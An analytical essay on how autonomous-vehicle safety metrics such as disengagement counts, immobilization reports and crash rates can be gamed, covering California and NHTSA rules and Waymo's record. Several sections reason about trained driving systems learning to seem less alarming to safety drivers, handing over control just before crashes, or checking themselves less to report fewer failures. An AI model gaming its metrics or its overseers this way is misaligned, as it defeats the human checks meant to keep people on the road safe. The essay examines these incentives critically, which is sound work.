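The written descriptions did little to settle the matter. In a 2020 article, the law firm Fenwick found that the most common explanation was "perception discrepancy", a term with no fixed meaning that could cover anything from a precaution to an extremely dangerous software fault. Toyota's research institute reported that the safety driver had acted proactively in almost all of its disengagements, while Pony.ai described each event in detail. Other companies reported "planned" disengagements, which might mean a deliberate test of a fault or software so immature that the company expected it to fail.

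### Ways to improve the number without improving the car

The easiest way to improve the reported rate was to drive easier miles. Suppose a car needs a takeover every 500 miles in the city and every 10,000 miles on the freeway. A company that drives 50,000 city miles reports 100 disengagements, or one every 500 miles. If it then adds 200,000 freeway miles, it reports 120 in total, or one every 2,083 miles, even though the car is no better. Fenwick writes that some companies accused competitors of choosing easier routes over time to make it look like they were progressing. Accusations from competitors are weak evidence, and outsiders could not check them because the reports did not divide miles by type of road.

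Companies could also do their difficult testing in another state, since hardly any other state required reports. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina, called comparisons between companies "worse than meaningless" in Stanford CIS's *Everyone hates California's self-driving car reports*. As a hypothetical, he said he would look good if he registered in California and never tested at all, and better still if he drove easy freeway miles there and did his real testing elsewhere. The choice of location could also make a company look worse. Fenwick quotes the reporter Jack Stewart, who imagined a company testing buggy new software near its Californian headquarters while its commercial service ran smoothly in Arizona. Its Californian number would look bad even though nobody had done anything wrong.

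A company could tell its safety drivers to wait longer before taking over. Philip Koopman, an engineer who specializes in autonomous vehicle safety, considered this a danger to everyone on the road, because the safety driver is the main protection during a test. He imagined a driver who lets the car run a red light late at night because no other traffic is around and a takeover would raise the disengagement count. Koopman stressed that he was describing an incentive, not accusing anyone. Even without instructions, drivers may hold back in borderline cases if everyone in the office knows the count.

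After a takeover, a company can replay the scene in a simulator to see what the car would have done on its own. If the simulated car hits nothing, the company can argue that safety didn't require the takeover and leave it out of its report. The wording of section 227.50 partly supported this argument. But Koopman pointed out that a simulated car that hits nothing may still have missed a pedestrian by only an inch. In its April 2025 draft, the DMV expressly told companies to report disengagements regardless of what their simulations predicted. This suggests that officials had seen companies leave out takeovers for this reason, although they named none.

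Finally, a company could claim that the rule did not apply. Companies had to report only on systems at level 3 or above on the automation scale of SAE International, an engineering standards body. At level 2 and below, a human must supervise the system at all times. But a prototype with a safety driver looks much like a driver-assistance system with an attentive owner, so its classification depends heavily on what the company says it is building. In December 2016, Uber put test cars on the streets of San Francisco without a permit, arguing that it needed none because a person was monitoring them. It stopped when the DMV revoked the cars' registrations.

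The DMV's reform addresses this by covering vehicles designed with the goal of driving without human monitoring, including those that can't yet do so. To decide whether a vehicle qualifies, the department can now consider the manufacturer's demonstrations, other regulators' reports and media coverage. This will make it harder for a company to present a car to investors as self-driving while describing it to the department as driver assistance.

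Cars also dropped out of the count when they entered commercial service. The reporting rule applied to testing permits, so a company with a deployment permit did not have to report the disengagements of its deployed cars. Even without any gaming, the reports therefore contained the least information about the cars that carried the most passengers.

### Two fleets with the same car

To isolate the effect of waiting, suppose two fleets each drive 100,000 miles on the same roads with the same software. Each fleet's cars get into 100 situations that look dangerous. Without intervention, they would recover in 80 and crash in 20, but the safety drivers cannot tell in advance which are which.

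Drivers in the cautious fleet take over early, in 60 of the harmless situations and all 20 of the dangerous ones. Drivers in the patient fleet wait until they are fairly sure the situation is dangerous. They take over in only 12 of the harmless situations and all 20 of the dangerous ones, but twice they are too late.

| | Cautious fleet | Patient fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Takeovers where the car would have recovered | 60 | 12 |
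| Takeovers where it would have crashed | 20 | 20 |
| Crashes | 0 | 2 |
| Miles per disengagement | 1,250 | 3,125 |
| Miles per disengagement without the harmless takeovers | 5,000 | 5,000 |

The patient fleet scores two and a half times as high on miles per disengagement, although its cars drive no better and it had the only two crashes.

The last row shows why the companies' argument for simulation was reasonable. An accurate simulator would remove the harmless takeovers from both totals, so the cautious fleet would no longer look worse. But the company runs the simulator and wants a low count. If its simulator wrongly labels half of the dangerous situations as harmless, the figure doubles to 10,000 miles. Even with a perfect simulator, the two fleets would only have equal figures, and another measure would have to capture the crashes.

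Needless takeovers do happen. In September 2025, Seegert and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich put open-source driving software in a Volkswagen van and drove it for 236 kilometres in ordinary traffic. They used the recorded data to sort all 30 disengagements. In six, the van had been driving safely and legally, but the driver had not trusted it. Leaving those out raises the distance per disengagement from 7.9 to 9.8 kilometres. Their sorting is probably more candid than a company's would be, since they controlled the logs and had no ranking to worry about, but they concede that the categories remain subjective.

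### What a system trained on takeovers would learn

Companies influence their safety drivers through instructions. A learning algorithm can influence them only through the way the car drives, but it can try far more variations. A rough model of a safety driver's decision is to take over when

actual risk + how alarming the car looks > what the driver will tolerate.

Training that penalizes takeovers lowers the takeover count whether the risk falls or the car merely looks less alarming, and the count doesn't distinguish between the two. In the simple model M = G + error, how alarming the car looks is part of the error, and the system can change it.

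The system will learn some useful behaviour. Five of the six needless takeovers in Munich happened as the van approached an object it had already detected. A system trained to avoid such takeovers would probably brake earlier and more gently, which passengers would also like. Other changes would reduce the number of takeovers more than they would help passengers. The Munich software several times lost track of an object that was still there. In one case it lost track of a bus ahead and began to accelerate towards it, which alerted the driver. A system that crept forward instead would alarm the driver later, even though its perception was just as wrong. Training on takeovers also wouldn't teach a car to slow down for dangers that the driver couldn't see either. Over time, smooth driving could also make the driver more tolerant, because people relax when nothing seems to go wrong.

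The Californian definition also counted disengagements in which the technology detected a failure. A system trained to reduce the whole count would therefore learn to hand over control less often, and a developer could achieve the same reduction by raising the threshold for an internal alarm. How often a system hands over control seems to depend heavily on such choices. For every 100 disengagements that Waymo's safety drivers initiated, its system initiated about 14 in 2019, 35 in 2020, 107 in 2021 and 4 in 2022. Skokan and Mareček list changes in software or test procedure among the possible reasons for the variation.

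All of this is inferred from the incentive, and nobody has shown that a road-going car has learned to keep its safety driver calm. The lane-following car that Kendall and colleagues trained drove on a short road and had little opportunity to do so. In simulation, however, they found that ending each run conservatively led to a better driving policy. Safety drivers may therefore teach a car better by stepping in early, but a company judged by its disengagements has a reason to want them to step in late.

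Takeovers don't all indicate unsafe driving, so two groups of developers who trained on them had to add information that a bare count leaves out. In *DRARL*, Zhou and colleagues (2025) first identify why each robotaxi disengagement happened and set aside those unrelated to the driving policy, such as when a driver casually took the wheel for a while. They then train the policy on simulated cases with similar causes, and report that it does not become overly conservative as a result. In the takeover logs that Ren and colleagues used, 35.8 percent of the problems concerned navigation, such as a missed right turn, which is annoying but usually not a safety problem.

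### The case for keeping the reports

The companies disliked the reports from the start. Waymo said the metric gave no relevant insight into its technology and did not distinguish Waymo from its competitors, and the head of another company called the metric "woefully inadequate" as a sign of readiness for commercial use. Fenwick adds that the reports discouraged companies from running useful tests that would cause many disengagements, and from testing in simulation, since fewer road miles made a company look less ready.

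The best reply was that the public had little other information. Apart from California's reports, according to Fenwick, companies released little more than footage of controlled demonstrations and safety reports that read like promotional material. A bad metric that every company has to publish may still be better than figures that companies choose to publish.

Skokan and Mareček also defend the reports as a record of progress. Across the companies they studied, the average distance between disengagements grew by about 1,100 kilometres a year, which they regard as a sign of maturing technology. Tracking progress is a more sensible use of the reports than ranking companies, because definitions are likely to vary less from year to year within one company than they do between companies. But the average would also rise if companies gradually reported fewer disengagements or chose easier roads,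 and Skokan and Mareček concede that they do not know how reporting policies changed. A regulator could have checked by asking each company to keep the same route and written reporting policy for several years.

### How California dropped the count

The DMV first tried to fix the metric. Its draft of April 25, 2025 kept disengagement reports but made them monthly instead of annual and introduced standard categories. Companies would have had to report every disengagement except expected ones, such as those planned as part of a test or those at the edge of the car's permitted area. One category covered any deactivation that the test driver considered appropriate, so companies could no longer have decided afterwards that a takeover had been unnecessary.

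The draft would have made companies' reports more honest, but it would also have strengthened their incentive to use safety drivers who are slow to take over. With every precautionary takeover counted, the cautious fleet in the example would always report 1,250 miles per disengagement and the patient one 3,125.

Companies objected and proposed to report system failures instead. The California DMV accepted the proposal in its *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text*, which explains the December 2025 revision. The department announced the adoption of the final rules on April 28, 2026, in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The department's final statement of reasons attributes the lack of "meaningful safety insights" to the many disengagements that happened for routine or discretionary reasons.

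The California DMV describes the old rule as having covered any deactivation, including routine ones, but section 227.50 covered only failures and takeovers required for safety. The description fits the 2025 draft much better. Companies did report precautionary takeovers under the old rule, though, so the DMV's description may still be accurate about the data they submitted.

The industry disliked the disengagement count and helped choose its replacement, which is a reason for suspicion, but critics outside the industry had also wanted the count gone. Koopman had urged California to collect measures of how safely companies conduct their road tests, such as crashes. The new system-failure reports differ from both the old count and Koopman's proposal.

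### What the replacements invite

Under the new rules, a company that tests with a driver must report each time the driver takes over because of a system failure. The rules define a system failure as a malfunction or degradation that prevents the automated driving system from reliably doing its part of the driving. The monthly report gives the time and coordinates of each takeover and its cause, which the company chooses from a list that includes software, hardware, weather and other road users. Takeovers made only out of caution no longer count, which removes the worst incentive of the old metric.

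But the company now has to decide whether something malfunctioned, and the Munich test illustrates how much discretion this leaves. The van was once turning left when a bus hid an oncoming car. The perception software correctly reported what it could see, but the planning software could not allow for hidden traffic, so the safety driver had to intervene even though no part had broken. Learned systems often fail this way, by doing what they were trained to do in a situation where it is wrong, so a definition based on malfunction may miss some of their most dangerous errors.

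Of the 30 disengagements in Munich, three came from hardware faults and one from a positioning error. A company that read the new definition narrowly would report only those four, or one every 59 kilometres. If it also counted errors in perception and planning, it would report 24, or one every 9.8 kilometres. (Both figures treat the five takeovers by a remote operator like the other disengagements.) The reported rate for the same van on the same rides could thus differ sixfold. A company also finds fewer malfunctions if its software checks for them less, so the count gives it a reason to monitor its own system less closely.

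Companies now report immobilizations for driverless cars. An immobilization occurs when a car stops in an active travel lane of a public road and cannot continue, so someone has to retrieve it or drive it, either on site or remotely. The old metric, disengagements, could miss these events because a stuck robotaxi can remain in autonomous mode the whole time. The report includes the speed limit, how many minutes the car was stopped, what the company tried first, and whether the car blocked emergency vehicles or railway tracks. According to the California State Assembly, the DMV had previously learned of such events only through news reports and social media.

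A company can lower its count on this metric in useful ways, by building cars that get stuck less often or that pull out of traffic before they stop. It can also rely more on remote assistants, employees who guide the car without driving it, because a stop that they resolve does not count. That is fine if they resolve it quickly, but the definition has no time limit. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo cars stopped in the road because the traffic lights were out, and later completed their trips. The Assembly's paper lists this as an example of immobilization. But if the cars resumed without anyone driving them, the stops would seem to fall outside the definition, no matter how long they lasted.

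Training a system directly on immobilizations would be more dangerous, because the simplest way for a car to avoid getting stuck is to keep moving when the right action is unclear. In October 2023, a human driver struck a pedestrian and threw the person into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car stopped, then moved again and dragged the pedestrian 20 feet. Staying still would have been safer but might have counted as an immobilization. The metric therefore needs to be paired with one that gets worse when cars keep moving in such situations. The new rules do require reports of crashes and, during testing, of hard braking.

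Immobilizations can also happen through no fault of the company. In 2023, activists stopped driverless cars by putting traffic cones on their hoods. A company could reasonably ask to exclude such cases, but then someone has to decide which other cases deserve an exception. Counting them all and letting the company label the cause is probably better, because readers can then calculate the figure with or without them.

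Companies had 120 days after the rules took effect to set up the new reports, so it is too early to say how the reports will work in practice.

### Choosing an event

Of the two replacements, the immobilization report is the better public metric, mainly because outsiders can see the event. In San Francisco, some people who saw cars blocking streets called 911, and officials can compare those calls with what a company reported. A system failure usually leaves evidence only in the company's own logs. When two events are similarly important, the one outsiders can see is the better metric because it is much harder to hide or rename.

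A more basic fault of the disengagement count was that it treated the use of a safeguard as a failure. Any metric that does this gives people a reason to use the safeguard less. Takeovers still reveal a lot about where a system struggles, so a regulator may want to know about them. It could ask for descriptions and recordings of individual cases, and avoid publishing a total that people would divide by miles driven. But the public would then get less information, and informing the public was the strongest argument for the old reports. A compromise would be to publish takeovers by severity, as Seegert and colleagues do, and to report precautionary ones separately without adding them to the rest.

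Whatever event a metric counts, its drafter should list the events that fall just outside the definition, such as a near miss that ended without a takeover, a stop that a remote assistant resolved after forty minutes, or an error that no one calls a malfunction. Companies will shift incidents from the counted kind toward these uncounted ones, and so will training. The definition can stand if the uncounted events are harmless, but if they are as bad as the ones it covers, the drafter needs to widen it or add a second metric that counts them.

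## Defining a rate: crashes per mile

A takeover or a stalled robotaxi is a sign that something may be wrong, but a crash that injures someone is the harm that road-safety rules exist to prevent. Training a system to have fewer injury crashes means training it to hurt fewer people, at least on roads where someone counts the crashes. Police and insurers keep their own records, so a company cannot easily relabel a crash as something else. Crash rates are therefore the strongest candidate for a metric that developers can safely optimize. But a crash rate is the number of crashes divided by exposure, an amount of activity such as miles driven, and it usually means little without a comparison to the rate for human drivers. Choices about how to count crashes, measure miles and make the comparison can change the result more than the cars' driving does.

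### The evidence on Waymo

The best outside evidence comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organization funded by American insurers. Its study, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin from 2021 to 2024. The study started with 1,692 crash reports that companies had filed with the federal government. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents. The study then excluded about a quarter of these because they happened off public roads, involved a human driving the Waymo car, or were not really crashes, such as a parking gate coming down on a car.

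The researchers then read the descriptions of the remaining 736 crashes, which involved several companies. For each one, they asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had carried no expensive sensors and no company name. They answered yes or maybe for 159 crashes, 64 of which involved a Waymo with nobody at the wheel.

Waymo's driverless cars covered about 50 million miles in that period, with 1.28 crashes per million miles. Human drivers in the same urban areas had 4.06 per million, excluding freeways. Waymo's rate was 68 percent lower, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 60 to 75 percent. The researchers sorted the crashes subjectively, but a rough check supports their ratings. The reports mentioned police involvement in 68 percent of the crashes rated as reportable, 42 percent of the maybes and 16 percent of the rest. The researchers also counted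 every maybe as reportable, so the real difference may be larger.

Waymo's own analysis, which is larger and more recent, covers 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026. It reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers, or 82 percent fewer. Crashes that set off an airbag were also 82 percent rarer, and crashes with a serious injury or a death were 95 percent rarer. The last figure is based on only about three crashes in Waymo's fleet. Waymo confirms serious injuries from police reports and marks a case as unknown until it has the report, so one late report of a serious injury could raise that rate by a third.

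Both analyses depend on crash reports that Waymo filed and mileage that it chose to publish. Insurance claims offer a partial check, because another driver can file a claim regardless of what Waymo reports. According to Waymo, a study of 25 million miles by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re found 88 percent fewer property-damage claims and 92 percent fewer injury claims than for human drivers. The finding that Waymo's cars crash less than people do on city streets is solid, though the exact percentage is uncertain. It does not automatically extend to other companies or to freeways.

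### What the federal order counts

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, collects the crash reports under its Standing General Order, which it issued in 2021 and has amended three times. The order requires named companies to report certain crashes of vehicles with driver assistance or an automated driving system (hardware and software that perform the whole driving task within set conditions).

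NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) defines a crash as any physical impact between a vehicle and another road user or property that "results or allegedly results" in damage, injury or death. A company's vehicle also counts as involved if its steering, braking or acceleration allegedly contributed to someone else's collision. For example, a robotaxi that swerves and causes another car to hit a lamp post counts as involved even if nothing touched it. The company must report once it learns of the facts or allegations from any source, including the news, whether or not it has verified them. The federal definition leaves companies much less to decide than California's disengagement rule, under which they had to judge whether safety had required a disengagement.

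Companies must report a crash within five days if it kills someone, sends someone to hospital, sets off an airbag or involves a strike on a pedestrian, cyclist or other person outside a car. For automated driving systems, the five-day deadline also applies if any vehicle needs towing. Companies report other damage-only crashes of these systems monthly. Since June 2025, they have had to do so only if the expected damage exceeds $1,000, if the automated vehicle was the only one involved, or if it struck another vehicle or object. They therefore no longer have to report a crash in which another driver hits their car and causes only minor damage.

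According to NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), the agency wanted to filter out many of the incidents in which another vehicle hit a stationary one, because reports of minor damage were less likely to help its investigations. Such incidents were common. Of the 577 crashes that Teoh and colleagues judged too minor for the police, the automated vehicle had been standing still in 368 and was the striking vehicle in only 46.

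The filtered count has a gap as a training objective, though. A car that brakes sharply for a plastic bag may get bumped from behind, and if the damage is light, the crash does not count. Training on this count would not penalize such bumps. Waymo's advantage is also least certain in rear-end collisions. In the IIHS study, Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91 percent less often than human drivers did. Other drivers ran into the back of Waymo's cars 40 percent less often, a difference that was not quite statistically significant. Inattentive drivers probably cause most of those crashes, but abrupt braking could contribute. NHTSA acknowledges that automation can contribute to a crash even when the vehicle is stationary, and relies on the criteria for injuries and airbags to catch the worse cases. If a regulator wanted to use the count as a target, it could add the minor bumps back as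 a monthly total, without requiring a report on each.

Whether a crash exceeds the $1,000 limit depends partly on how a company builds its cars. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) points out that driverless cars carry expensive sensors that a minor impact can damage, so the same bump is more likely to exceed the limit on a robotaxi than on a family car. A company that fitted cheaper sensors would report fewer crashes even if its cars drove no better.

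The change in a vehicle's speed during the collision is a more stable measure of severity. Waymo estimates that in 41 percent of the crashes it reported, neither vehicle's speed changed by as much as 1 mph. But no reliable figure exists for human drivers, and Waymo calculates its figure from its own sensor data. A regulator that used this measure would therefore replace a limit that anyone can apply with one that is harder to shift but also harder to check.

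### The thirty seconds before impact

A crash counts under the order if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. Without this window, a system could hand control back to a person an instant before a collision, and the record would show a human driver. Training could produce this behavior without anyone intending it. If it penalized crashes in autonomous mode but not handovers, a last-second handover would be a very effective way to score well. The 30-second window is hard to evade because a car at 30 mph covers a quarter of a mile in that time, and few crashes are foreseeable from that far away.

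NHTSA instead justifies the window as a way to allow for the time a handover takes and for confusion about whether the person or the system is driving. For the same reason, the order also covers failed attempts to switch the system on.

The drawback is that the reports include crashes in which the system played no part. In 107 of the 977 incidents in the IIHS study, the automation was not driving in the lead-up to the crash. Researchers judging the software need to exclude these cases, but officials worried about last-second handovers need to see them. In an April comment, IIHS (2026) asked the agency to also record who or what was driving immediately before impact, which would serve both purposes. Teoh and colleagues sensibly still counted a crash as the system's if a human supervisor took over only to avoid an imminent collision.

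### One fleet with four crash rates

The definition of a crash can decide whether a fleet looks safer or more dangerous than human drivers. The IIHS data allow at least four rates for Waymo's driverless cars over the same 50 million miles:

| Crashes that count | Number | Per million miles | Compared with the human rate of 4.06 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All reported crashes on public roads | 372 | 7.4 | 83% higher |
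| Those a person would or might report to the police | 64 | 1.28 | 68% lower |
| Only those a person would clearly report | 25 | 0.50 | 88% lower |
| Of the 64, those to which the Waymo was or may have been the main contributor | 10 | 0.20 | 95% lower |

The first comparison is unfair to Waymo because it counts Waymo's scrapes and taps but only those human crashes serious enough for a police report. The last is unfair to human drivers because their rate includes crashes that someone else caused. An opponent of Waymo or an advertiser could therefore mislead readers by quoting only the row that suits them, even though the figures are accurate.

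Counting every crash above a certain severity is simpler than counting only the crashes that a company caused, and it gives a better incentive, even though it seems wrong to penalize a car for another driver's mistake. If only the crashes it caused counted, the company would have a reason to dispute fault in every case, and training on the metric would not teach its system to avoid other people's mistakes, as good drivers do.

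Another mismatch comes from comparing crashes with crashed vehicles. In 2022, police in the United States recorded about 5.9 million crashes, involving 10.5 million vehicles, over 3.2 trillion miles of driving. That is 1.9 crashes per million miles, but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A company's figure is a count of its own vehicles that crashed, so it should be compared with the second rate. As Waymo explains, comparing it with the first rate makes the company look almost twice as bad as it is, relative to human drivers.

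Crashes per mile also shows reductions in crashes more directly than miles per crash does. Suppose one company improves from 250,000 to 500,000 miles per crash and another from 750,000 to 1 million. Both have gained 250,000 miles per crash, but crashes per mile have fallen by half for the first company and by a quarter for the second.

### Who reports the miles

NHTSA receives crash reports, but companies do not have to tell it how many vehicles they run or how far those vehicles drive. Its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that the agency has not adjusted its crash counts for either. In 2023, the driverless cars of Cruise, then Waymo's main rival, had 38 crashes that the IIHS researchers rated as possibly reportable to the police, compared with 16 for Waymo's. Waymo's cars drove 9.1 million driverless miles that year, but Cruise had released too little mileage data for the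 researchers to calculate its rate. Its larger count alone therefore does not prove that its cars crashed more often per mile.

In its comment, IIHS asked NHTSA to require reporting of monthly mileage by location. NHTSA declined in May 2026, describing the order as an early-warning mechanism for defects and "not currently a program designed to support normalized, 'apples-to-apples' comparison scorecards". It argued that requiring mileage would change the order's focus and add to its burden, and that it can still request the figures when it investigates.

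That is reasonable for finding defects. If several cars make the same dangerous mistake, the agency should investigate however far the fleet has driven. But people will calculate rates anyway, as they did with California's disengagement reports, and they will have to use whatever mileage companies publish. Companies with good rates have more reason to publish their mileage, so the published rates will tend to make the industry look safer than it is. NHTSA plans to make the order a permanent regulation, which would be a good time to add mileage to the required reports.

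A company could still easily improve a single total by driving less demanding miles. Less obviously, it could lower its injury rate by driving more miles with empty cars, even if the cars drove no better. Robotaxis travel many miles without a passenger, and a crash is less likely to injure anyone when one of the vehicles is empty. Nobody was inside the Waymo in 31 of the 64 crashes in the IIHS study. Of those 31, 81 percent caused only property damage, compared with 55 percent of the crashes in which the Waymo had occupants.

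Waymo replies that its figures include injuries to people outside its cars, and that its airbags inflate whether or not anyone is inside. Since crashes that set off airbags fell by as much as injury crashes did, the lack of passengers in some cars probably explains little of the present difference. Regulators could settle the matter by requiring companies to report mileage by month, place and type of road, with separate figures for miles driven with and without passengers.

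Even an accurate crash rate doesn't measure total driving. Teoh and colleagues note that robotaxis could cancel some of their benefit by adding traffic. But at Waymo's current crash rates, its cars would have to drive more than five miles for every human mile they replaced before injury crashes increased.

### Finding comparable human drivers

Crash rates vary a great deal from place to place, so both analyses compare Waymo with local data on human drivers rather than the national average. Both also exclude freeways from the human figures. Teoh and colleagues use whole urban areas, so their San Francisco figures include Oakland. Waymo uses the counties where it operates and gives more weight to the parts where its cars drive most.

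The two analyses also treat unreported crashes differently. IIHS says about half of all crashes and a third of injury crashes are never reported to police, partly because drivers fear higher insurance premiums. Teoh and colleagues left the human count unchanged and removed from Waymo's count the crashes that a person would not have reported. Waymo instead raises the human figure for injury crashes, assuming that 32 percent go unreported. Multiplying Waymo's human figure by 0.68 removes that correction and shows how much of the difference it explains.

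| Human injury crashes per million miles | IIHS | Waymo | Waymo without the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.33 | 1.95 | 1.33 |
| Los Angeles | 1.73 | 2.49 | 1.69 |
| Austin | 1.42 | 3.25 | 2.21 |
| San Francisco | 1.27 | 6.71 | 4.56 |

The correction accounts for nearly all of the difference in Phoenix and Los Angeles. In San Francisco, Waymo's human benchmark is still more than three times as high as the IIHS benchmark. The most likely reason is the choice of area, since Waymo drives mainly in the dense city itself.

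Waymo has 76 percent fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark in San Francisco by the IIHS figures and 90 percent fewer by its own. But if a rule allowed half the human rate, the limit there would be about 0.6 injury crashes per million miles on one benchmark and 3.4 on the other. A company with a rate of 2 would fail the first and pass the second. The rule therefore has to specify the area, the types of road and the correction for unreported crashes, because if the rule refers only to "the human crash rate", companies will choose the benchmark.

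The average driver may also be the wrong standard. The human figures include people who are drunk, distracted or aggressive, so beating them does not show that a car drives as well as a careful person. Data on how far sober, attentive people drive are scarce, so nobody can calculate a separate crash rate for them. According to Waymo, the insurance study compared the company's cars with other recent models, which have better safety features than older ones, and still found 86 percent fewer property-damage claims and 90 percent fewer injury claims.

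### Why deaths are too rare to count on

Deaths are the least ambiguous outcome and the hardest to hide, so a regulator might want to use them alone. They are too rare for that. If deaths occur independently at a constant rate of r per mile, the chance of seeing none in n miles is

e^(−rn).

If a fleet's true death rate is r per mile, its chance of driving n miles without a death falls to 5 percent when rn is about 3. When a fleet has driven n miles without a death, regulators can therefore rule out, with 95 percent confidence, any death rate above about 3/n.

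In recent years the American rate has been between 1.1 and 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet would have to drive roughly 250 to 270 million miles without a death just to show that it was no worse than average. One death would raise the 3 in the formula to 4.7 and the required distance to about 400 million miles or more.

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation did this calculation in *Driving to Safety* (2016) and got 275 million miles. They estimated that 100 test cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover that distance, and concluded that developers could not prove safety by test driving alone. The required distance has hardly changed, but fleets are now much larger, and Waymo's total through June 2026 is almost that high. Waymo still publishes no separate comparison for deaths because it has not driven enough for a statistically significant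 one.

A record without deaths can look more impressive than it is. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes among automated vehicles through 2024. Over the same years and in the same places, human drivers were involved in fatal crashes 4,895 times in 222 billion miles. At that rate, a fleet driving Waymo's 50 million miles would average about one fatal crash, and would have none about a third of the time.

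More frequent outcomes give an answer much sooner. The next table applies the same formula to Waymo's human benchmarks and to the national death rate, which counts people instead of vehicles.

| Outcome | Human rate per million miles | Miles without one needed to rule out a rate that high |
|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 3.77 | 0.8 million |
| Airbag deployment | 1.61 | 1.9 million |
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 14 million |
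| Death | 0.011 to 0.012 | 250 to 270 million |

Crash rates for small fleets should be interpreted cautiously, even for common outcomes. In the IIHS study, Austin was the only city where Waymo's crash rate exceeded the human one, by 3 percent. That figure came from two crashes in 555,000 miles, which is compatible with a true rate from about 0.4 to 13 crashes per million miles. If a regulator published a ranking based on such rates, it would mostly reflect chance.

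Developers also change their software constantly. Between the end of 2024 and June 2026, Waymo's fleet averaged about 12 million driverless miles a month. At that rate, another 250 million miles would take around 20 months, and the software would be quite different by then. Waymo's figures combine every version since it began driverless service, so a somewhat worse version could run for a long time before it noticeably changed the total. With a fleet of this size, a regulator can get a usable rate of injuries or airbag deployments for a recent version within weeks, but not a usable rate of deaths.

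### Near misses and simulated crashes

A learning algorithm needs far more feedback than a statistician does. In 271 million miles, Waymo's fleet had about 180 injury crashes and about three with a serious injury or a death. An algorithm that learned only from the serious ones would receive a signal roughly once every 90 million miles. Developers therefore add near misses to the reward, so it again includes a proxy that can diverge from the goal.

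A near miss is often defined by time to collision, the distance to another road user divided by the speed at which the two are closing. If a developer penalizes every moment below two seconds, the system will learn to keep its distance from traffic it can see, but not to slow down beside a row of parked vans, because it can't calculate a time to collision for a child hidden behind one until the child steps out.

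The mix of near misses also matters. Suppose a fleet has 10,000 near misses a year. The 9,000 in slow queues lead to one crash, and the 1,000 at junctions lead to nine. If training removes 5,000 of the near misses in queues, total near misses fall by half but crashes fall by only about 6 percent. Weighting each kind of near miss by how often it ends in injury helps, as does checking those weights again once a new system is on the road.

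Simulation can test driving software in crashes without hurting anyone. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its own software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence about mistakes that people make, but human crashes contain few examples of mistakes that only software would make. The company that built the software also ran the simulation.

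NHTSA has refused to collect data on near misses, saying it would burden companies. Outside researchers therefore cannot yet use official data to check whether near misses and crashes rise and fall together in automated fleets.

### What happened in 2026 without a crash

Waymo's crash figures improved its reputation, but several other problems damaged it. In April, six of its cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned freeway construction zones in Phoenix, five on the same day, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Waymo eventually had 13 such incidents in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area, according to Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?*, and recalled about 4,000 vehicles. SFist (2026) reported in May that the company had paused freeway rides in several cities. A day earlier, it had stopped all service in Atlanta, San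 Antonio, Houston and Dallas because of extreme weather and cars driving into flooded areas, a problem that had led to a recall two weeks before.

The problem came back after Waymo resumed freeway driving. On November 5, three of its cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). In another incident, a Waymo tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic on Highway 280. The California DMV barred the company from the state's freeways on November 11. The department cited "recurring incursions" into construction zones, and Waymo responded that the incidents on Route 101 had caused no collisions or injuries (Paoletto, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, 2026). Waymo then paused all freeway driving, which it had offered in five of its 13 operating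 areas (Aguilar Prieto, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, 2026).

Both sides could be right. A car that drives into a closed work zone and hits nothing has not had a crash under the federal order. If it keeps moving, it hasn't had an immobilization under California's new rules either. But it has put road workers at risk, and enough incursions will eventually kill someone. The crash comparisons would have missed the problem anyway, because both exclude freeways. Waymo had no driverless freeway service during the IIHS study, and Waymo's own analysis excludes freeways because the company has driven too few miles on them.

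Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that the cars repeatedly failed to slow or stop for school buses on city streets. Children may cross in front of a stopped bus, so this is dangerous even though often no child is there. The article also reports that NHTSA's head told the industry in July to stop its cars from getting in the way of first responders, and that the agency is planning tests of such behaviour.

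Blocked emergency crews are a harder case for any crash metric, because a patient may be hurt or die from the delay without a collision. Yarin and Anand (2026), in *Why Crash Rate Only Tells Half of the AV Safety Story*, describe a Waymo that held up an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin until a police officer climbed in and moved the car. Yarin and Anand, who both worked on safety at the ride-hailing company Lyft, also mention about 99 calls that Waymo made to 911 in its first nine months in Austin, for passengers who had passed out or could not get out. Drivers used to handle many of these situations, and no mandated metric had covered that part of their work.

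### Gaming or incomplete coverage

The crash rate's incomplete coverage is a better explanation for these failures than gaming. Gaming would mean that Waymo improved its crash rate at the expense of what the rate leaves out, and nothing published so far shows that it did. Waymo expanded to freeways and new cities, whereas a company that wanted to protect its crash rate would have stayed on familiar streets. The insurance claims agree with the crash reports, which would be unlikely if Waymo were hiding or reclassifying many crashes. Waymo's safety committee also reviewed the April incidents in Phoenix, and the company described them in its recall report.

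However, outsiders cannot rule out a milder form of the problem. Developers have limited time, and they may have spent it on preventing collisions because everyone watches the collision figures. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, agents shift effort away from unmeasured tasks in this way without any dishonesty. A learned system could show the same pattern if its training objective penalized collisions heavily and passing a closure sign only lightly. Waymo has not published its training objective, so this is speculation.

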